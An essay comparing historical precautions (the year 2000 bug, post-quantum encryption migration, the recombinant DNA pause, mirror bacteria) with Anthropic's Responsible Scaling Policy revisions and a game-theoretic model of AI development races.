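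Suppose a hospital starts moving to quantum-resistant encryption at the end of 2026 and needs four years to finish. Its patient records must stay secret for ten years and its contract negotiations for three. In *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, Goldberg and Voci (2026) say stolen data typically stays valuable for three to ten years to the kind of attackers they have in mind.

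| Data | x + y | Computer arrives at the end of 2035 (z = 9) | Computer arrives at the end of 2030 (z = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 10 + 4 = 14 | 5 years late | 10 years late |
| Contract negotiations | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 years to spare | 3 years late |

A patient record sent at the end of 2030, just before the hospital finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption, must stay secret until the end of 2040. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2035, anyone who copied the record in transit can read it for the last five of those years. To protect every record against a computer arriving in 2035, the hospital would have had to start switching in 2021.

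For signatures, x is zero, so the organisation is late only if y > z. The hospital would finish replacing its signatures just in time if a quantum computer arrived in 2030.

### How the estimates changed in 2026

Until recently, typical forecasts had such a computer arriving in 2035 or later. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline for completing the change to 2029. It cited two results announced on the same day the week before. Google had found a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, and the company Oratomic had estimated that a machine built from neutral atoms could break it with only about 10,000 qubits.

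Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer uses many physical qubits to imitate one reliable qubit. Designs based on superconducting circuits typically need about a thousand physical qubits for each reliable one, but Oratomic calculated that designs based on neutral atoms need only three or four. Google's faster method also reduces the amount of computation, and the two reductions multiply.

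Google moved its own deadline to 2029, and the chief technology officer of IBM's quantum security group said attacks on a few very valuable targets were possible as early as that year. In October, the French company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its "cat qubits", which are designed to resist one type of error, could break RSA-2048 in three days (Ivezic, 2026).

All of these figures are for machines that nobody has built, and nobody has yet shown that any design works at the necessary scale. Cloudflare sells network security, so it has a commercial interest in urgency. But the people building quantum computers have also brought their deadlines forward, which is harder to explain as salesmanship.

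The estimates may also become less public. Google proved that it had the faster method without revealing it, and Oratomic withheld important details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had warned in late 2025 that researchers would stop publishing such estimates to avoid helping attackers. If they did, defenders would know less about how much time they had.

### Standards, deadlines and progress

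The replacement methods run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open competition to choose them, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, including ML-DSA, produce digital signatures.

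Official deadlines followed. They differ by type of system:

| Requirement in the United States | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| New encryption in the most sensitive federal systems | 31 December 2030 |
| New signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| End of approval for RSA and elliptic-curve methods, under NIST's 2024 guidance | 2035 |

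The first date comes from EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026), and Goldberg and Voci describe the others. The June 2026 executive order set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines, which are stricter than NIST's. But if a quantum computer arrives in 2030, federal agencies could meet the 2031 deadline for signatures and still be a year late.

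Web traffic has moved quickly to quantum-resistant encryption. The share of human web traffic to Cloudflare using it rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to about half by the end of the year, according to InfoQ (2025). By April 2026 it was over 65%, and in June Goldberg and Voci put the share of browser traffic at over two-thirds.

Those figures cover only encryption, and only traffic on one company's network. The change to new signatures has barely begun. Browsers, servers and the authorities that vouch for websites all have to upgrade together, and the new signatures are larger, which can slow connections. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still lists routers, firewalls, email servers and databases among the products without widely available quantum-resistant versions.

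A system that supports the new methods also needs to stop accepting the old ones, because an attacker may otherwise be able to force a connection back to the weaker method. Attackers did this with SSLv3, an old web encryption protocol, after researchers exposed a flaw in it in 2014. Servers had kept it so that older browsers could connect, and the industry took years to turn it off. Goldberg and Voci criticize the executive order for not specifying whether agencies must turn off the old methods.

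*What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* (Lynn, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, major technology companies were urging customers to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster, after frontier AI companies told the US government about new findings on the encryption now in use. But the replacements could have weaknesses too. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) advises organisations to switch now but not to rely on the new encryption alone. Web browsers already follow that advice by combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have to break both.

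### Old RSA keys and ordinary computers

Ordinary computers also threaten short RSA keys. In 2020 researchers used them to factor an 829-bit number from a public set of RSA challenges. They spread the work over many processor cores; a single core would have needed about 2,700 years.

Specialists generally regard 1,024-bit keys as vulnerable to attackers with a great deal of computing power. RSA-2048 remains far out of reach of this approach, since NIST's ratings of key strength imply that breaking it takes about four billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key.

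The safeguard against this threat is a longer key. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, and anyone still using them is in the same position as the organisations that kept using MD5 long after better methods existed.

### Why engineers acted in time

In both cases, engineers agreed on how the failure would happen. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, and specialists can check the mathematics of Shor's method. De Havilland's engineers had no agreed account of metal fatigue in cabins, nor did the doctors and technicians who first saw the Therac-25's burns have one of what caused them.

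The year 2000 bug also had a deadline that no manager could postpone, whereas companies could always put off fixing memory errors for another year. The date when quantum computers will threaten current encryption can only be estimated, and the estimate moved by about five years in a single week. Governments have instead set fixed deadlines for the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

Engineers also knew how to fix the year 2000 bug. Storing a year as four digits is simple, although it was hard to find every place that needed the change. The quantum-resistant algorithm ML-KEM took years of research, but software companies can now install it without inventing anything.

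Finally, those who had to pay for the year 2000 repair would have suffered much of the loss from not doing it. A company whose billing system failed would lose its own money, and its auditors made sure the directors knew. By contrast, makers of insecure software left their customers to bear most of the losses from memory errors. With recorded data, those who must pay for the fix also bear less of the loss, because a hospital that delays exposes its patients more than itself. Quantum-resistant encryption still spread quickly on the web, probably because Cloudflare and a few browser makers could turn it on for everyone by default, which nobody can do for signatures.

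Both repairs required more than the ordinary replacement of old systems. The year 2000 work took audit rules, government campaigns and two new American laws, one of which limited companies' liability to encourage them to share what they knew. The change of encryption has needed an eight-year competition and an executive order. These cases support the claim that engineers can act before the harm occurs, but in both, people had to plan for it.

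### The four dates

| Event | Year 2000 bug | Quantum attacks on encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers recognised the hazard | 1960, when Bemer and others began lobbying | 1994, with Shor's method |
| A safeguard existed | by 1960, as four-digit years | by 2022, when Cloudflare turned on an early version; NIST standards in August 2024 |
| The safeguard was in general use | late 1999 | new encryption on about half of human web traffic to Cloudflare by late 2025; new signatures not yet |
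| First serious harm | January 2000, with the wrong screening results | none known by December 2026 |

The year 2000 repair came almost forty years after the first calls for four-digit years, and at most a few months before the first serious harm. On the web, quantum-resistant encryption has also come before the harm so far, but it can't protect anything that an attacker recorded before a website adopted it.

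## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1976

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments over a hazard that nobody had observed, unlike the year 2000 bug, which engineers could demonstrate in advance.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it every time the cell divides and may make the proteins that the added genes encode.

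### The experiment that raised the alarm

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. His plan included putting DNA containing the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's guts and spread the virus's genes. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and in the autumn postponed that part of the experiment. This history comes largely from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who issued the US government's later rules.

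Such experiments soon became much easier. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to join genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Meanwhile, other scientists were requesting the materials. Some planned the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

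### The Berg letter

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published an open letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can multiply by itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

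Many scientists protested the pause, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, 60 of them from outside the United States, along with lawyers and 16 journalists.

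The scientists had little evidence about how dangerous the organisms were, because the experiments that might have settled the question were among those they had paused. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone believed the work could proceed with no hazard at all.

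On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might have to pay if an experiment hurt somebody, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might have authority over the scientists' laboratories. Berg recalled that some of them "blanched". The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and by noon the next day the conference had approved it with four or five votes against, including Watson's and Cohen's. The day after that, the new NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

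### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out a simple principle. Scientists should estimate how dangerous an experiment might be and use containment to match. It resembles the if-then commitments that AI companies began to make in 2023, which tie stated safeguards to stated capabilities. The statement described four levels:

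| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | makes a new kind of organism that is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | no sucking liquid into tubes by mouth, cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | might well make an organism that causes disease or disrupts nature | gloves, low air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
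| High | might make an organism that causes severe harm | air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels, and scientists were to put them off. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins.

Brenner had championed the weakened bacteria at the meeting as a biological safeguard. Laboratory rules fail when people are careless, but a bacterium that can't live outside the laboratory should die even if somebody spills it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, disabled genes in *E. coli* so that the bacteria needed a nutrient they wouldn't find in a sewer. The statement predicted that weakened organisms could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". It also told scientists to test the organisms rigorously before relying on them, and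 allowed for looser physical precautions as the organisms improved.

In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which assigned each type of experiment levels of physical and biological containment. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They applied only to NIH-supported research, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes.

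The public argument continued after the guidelines came out. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for three months and then extended the ban to six. Members of Congress drafted bills to control the research, but none became law.

### Why the rules became looser

The Asilomar statement recommended starting with strict precautions and revising them as scientists learned more. The NIH did not substantially change its guidelines until the end of 1978. By then, a 1977 conference had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. Biologists had also learned that different species often exchange DNA in nature, so the new combinations of DNA were less unnatural than they had seemed.

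By 1995, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Most were unregulated by then, and Berg and Singer report that some good high schools taught them.

### Why the pause held

The pause lasted only seven months and let biologists continue nearly all their other work. The scientists who proposed it had kept the list of suspended experiments short so that others would accept it. The later rules disrupted research more because they restricted some work to high-security laboratories, which were scarce. Watson complained of spending a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science.

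The field was also small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thinks made a voluntary agreement easier. He thinks one would be much harder now because there are more scientists and competition is fiercer. People in a small field know who is doing what, and everyone in Berg's field had heard about the experiment he gave up.

Public funding explains the pause less well than it explains the rules that followed. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw a laboratory's money for breaking its guidelines. But nobody enforced the pause itself, as Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace gives more weight to informal pressure among scientists and to their fear that the government would regulate them if they did nothing.

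Commercial pressure was low but had already begun, as the historian Doogab Yi (2025) shows. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's company, Genentech, followed in 1976. Companies had no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines, but Berg thought they did so more carefully than most universities, because their neighbours would otherwise have picketed them. He also believed Congress lost interest in banning the research once investors could make money from it. Companies seem to have accepted containment they could afford, while the prospect of profit made a ban much less likely.

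The hazard was also unusually easy to avoid. A dangerous recombinant organism would exist only if somebody made it, so scientists could be sure of preventing the harm by not making one. Memory errors, by contrast, were already in millions of computers when companies began to take them seriously.

Such restraint is uncommon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat similar cases in history. It lists a small field, an obvious risk and the threat of government action among the conditions that make such restraint more likely.

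### What the critics said

Critics objected that the scientists had defined the problem to suit themselves. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said they felt unqualified to answer ethical questions for everybody else, and Berg said they felt they had no control over germ warfare. One working group did call for a treaty against military uses. The omission looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer weapons. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that the conference should have focused on deliberate misuse.

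The public had little say either. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the conference an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public could take part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants had looked mainly at experiments they wanted to do. They also tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had affected his work.

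Others thought the scientists had worried too much, and Watson came to regard the whole exercise as a mistake. Berg later agreed that "we overestimated the risks", but said that caution had been sensible without data. In fact, two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. Even so, the pause seems reasonable, since delaying a few experiments by seven months was a small sacrifice for finding out whether the danger was serious.

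The safeguards might not have worked against a real danger. Years later Church and his colleagues tested the kind of weakened *E. coli* that laboratories had relied on, and found that it could survive by feeding on the contents of wild *E. coli* that broke open nearby. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if one escape would devastate civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

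The case therefore supports the engineers' expectation that people will invent safeguards in time and install them. It can't support their third claim, that the safeguards will work, because the danger turned out to be close to nonexistent. The safeguards also began outside ordinary development, when Pollack, who had no official responsibility for safety, objected to somebody else's experiment.

### Mirror bacteria

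Biologists recently gave a similar warning at a much earlier stage. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* of the danger from mirror bacteria, and the wider scientific community has since taken up the warning, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against these bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop them.

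Nobody has made mirror life. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the science writer Tom Ireland (2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. Experts thought it would take another 10 to 30 years. That is much more warning than the biologists of 1974 had. Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar prepared for dangers more than fifteen years away.

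Scientists have agreed fairly easily about the final step, building a whole mirror organism, because few of them have any reason to do it. The earlier steps are harder to restrict. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and may make good medicines, and other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Together, the two lines of work could make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

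Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict research on mirror life (Cara, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, June 2026). *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help people respond to an escape, but it wouldn't give them a treatment. For now, the main safeguard is scientists' choice not to build the organisms, which will have to hold for decades as the work becomes easier.

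### The four dates

| Event | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists recognised the hazard | June 1971, when Pollack telephoned Berg | 1992, with the first warnings |
| A safeguard existed | July 1974, as a pause; February 1975, as containment rules | voluntary restraint only |
| The safeguard was in general use | July 1974 for the pause; June 1976 for the full NIH guidelines | no group known to be building them in July 2026 |
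| First serious harm | none documented | none, since nobody has built one |

The pause on recombinant DNA research began three years after Pollack's call and about a year after Boyer described the technique that made the experiments easy. It came before any serious harm, but nobody can say how long before, because no such harm occurred.

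## Anthropic's promise to pause and the pressure of competition, 2023–2026

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 belonged to a small field with little money at stake. In September 2023 Anthropic made a comparable promise in an industry where companies were competing hard to build the most capable AI. It said it would stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever the safeguards for them were not ready. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause.

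### The 2023 policy

The promise was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy relied on if-then commitments that required specific safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold concerned help with making biological weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

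Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described in detail ASL-2, for the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company can build models before it can meet the safety rules for their level. Suppose tests in March show that a new model could help a biology graduate grow a dangerous virus, and the filters that would block such help won't be ready until June. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would hold the model back until June even if a rival released a similar one in April.

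With its promise to pause, Anthropic put in writing the engineers' expectation that safeguards will arrive before danger. The promise also addressed one of the weaker premises behind that expectation, that there will be time to fix the problems people find, because a company willing to stop can make that time.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, that governments would turn parts of it into law, and that a model crossing a threshold would give everyone evidence of danger to act on. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such a framework.

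The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

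Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too, though it gave a reason for each change and none was drastic. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

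### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do:

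| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons worse than past catastrophes | extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that could stop most states from stealing the weights |
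| Automating the work of top research teams, including in AI | run ambitious security projects, log and check all critical AI development, publish externally reviewed reports | make the same argument for the strongest states and for malicious employees with full access |

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the last column "unilaterally". They include much of what the old policy would have required of Anthropic alone. Williams and Freund point out that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

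Two kinds of document partly replace the promise. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals with target dates, on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company has met some of these goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to find weaknesses at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

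The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. The reports also cover models used inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has also been able to demand a review.

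### Anthropic's reasons

The capability thresholds had proved much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. This should worry engineers who expect problems to become obvious early, because Anthropic was looking hard for this one and still could not tell whether it had arrived.

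Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would see the danger and coordinate. It now describes US federal politics as focused on competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety.

Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The highest security level defined by RAND, an American research institute, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

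Anthropic also argued that if one developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The case for dropping the promise to pause depends mostly on the argument about rivals. Vague thresholds alone don't justify dropping it, because a company can treat an unclear result as if the threshold had been reached, as Anthropic says it did. Slow governments and very expensive safeguards matter mainly because somebody else may go ahead in the meantime. With no competitors, Anthropic could have waited for better tests and better security.

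### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It promises delays only for "highly capable" models, defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a rival merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

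The appendix therefore contains no promise about a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Stopping would hurt a company most in such a race, which is the case that people who worry about competition have in mind. In the virus example, Anthropic would still plan to have its filters ready, because it has committed to keeping ASL-3 protections whatever others do. But Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would hold the model back if the filters were late.

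Anthropic has since revised the text four times. In April 2026, it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of willingness, and the company would not break it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

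The threshold for highly capable models has also changed. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If AI made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress at its old pace, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

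### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case against the company in April 2026. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Others say the company used the promise to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones.

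Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts part of this. He says that much of the original text, and many employees' statements, made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this was poor judgement. He still considers the new policy a substantial improvement, because precise thresholds chosen years in advance had led the company to work on the wrong things.

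Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on similar grounds. He argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding rules well, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a very burdensome safeguard or a pause.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, which they prefer. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that it was adding little to the risk. They had never thought a pause likely. But they think withdrawing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will cause much less alarm than breaking a promise.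 They also worry that other companies will weaken their own rules without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the new reports but feared that danger might now build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He took the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

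The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company made the promise and then expected no consequences for breaking it. Few people on either side seem to believe that one company could have kept such a promise through a close race. If they are right, a builder can sincerely want safeguards to come first, publicly commit to that, and still be unable to guarantee it.

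### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the logic of such a race ten years before Anthropic wrote its policy, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team has a skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill counts for more in the race than risk-taking does.
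- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- *e* is the teams' enmity. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

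Take the case in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount *x*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so it expects to gain *xes*/*μ*. But it was going to win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases disaster is now more likely by *x*, which costs it *x*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, and that happens at

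*s* = *μ*/(*ne*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With *μ* = 1 the results are:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | *μ*/(*ne*) | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | none |

The model is a good test of Rohin Shah's view of competition. He thinks racing is against every developer's interest, because a company that cuts corners gets only a little further ahead while raising the chance of a disaster that would ruin it too.

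With two teams and an enmity of 0.2, he is right. If both take full precautions, each has an expected value of 0.9. A team that cuts its safety level to 0.9 wins more often, but its expected value falls to about 0.86, so it has no reason to race, whatever it thinks of its rival's character.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, Shah's claim holds for the group but not for each team. If both take full precautions, each can expect 0.5. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9, its own expectation rises to about 0.54, so both teams have an incentive to cut. They keep cutting until both are at 0.5, where each can expect only 0.25. Both would do better if neither cut its safety, but neither can bring that about alone. In general, Shah's claim holds for every team only if *ne* is no greater than *μ*. When *μ* = 1, it holds for two teams up to an enmity of 0.5, but for five teams only up to 0.2.

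Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, but their leaders' statements suggest that enmity toward some rivals is not low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one reason for not stopping. The argument in version 3.0 that careful developers must stay at the front also assumes that it matters a great deal who wins.

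Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another. If every team's skill is public, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The second team can overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its margin divided by *e*. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the margin averages one third, which lowers average safety from 0.5 to about 0.33. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are probably nearer to this case than to complete ignorance. Anthropic's appendix follows the same logic, since the company promises to wait for as long as it has a significant lead.

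The model leaves out several things that could help. Its teams can't sign an agreement, and no regulator or customer penalises the careless ones. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, although in practice some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model also leaves out things that could make matters worse. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas real companies disagree about the risk, and one that thought it negligible would see no reason to hold back. There is also only one race, with one outcome, so nobody can learn from failure. The numbers are therefore not a forecast, but the model does show that fear of a shared disaster isn't always enough to stop people from racing towards it.

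### Rivals' rules and shorter tests

OpenAI added a similar exception when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, but by 2025 two leading developers had published rules that allowed them to loosen their safeguards in response to a competitor's weaker ones.

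Competition also affects how long companies test. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4, the company's main model of 2023, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That may well be true, but automated tests mostly look for dangers that people have already thought of, and testers need time to find the others.

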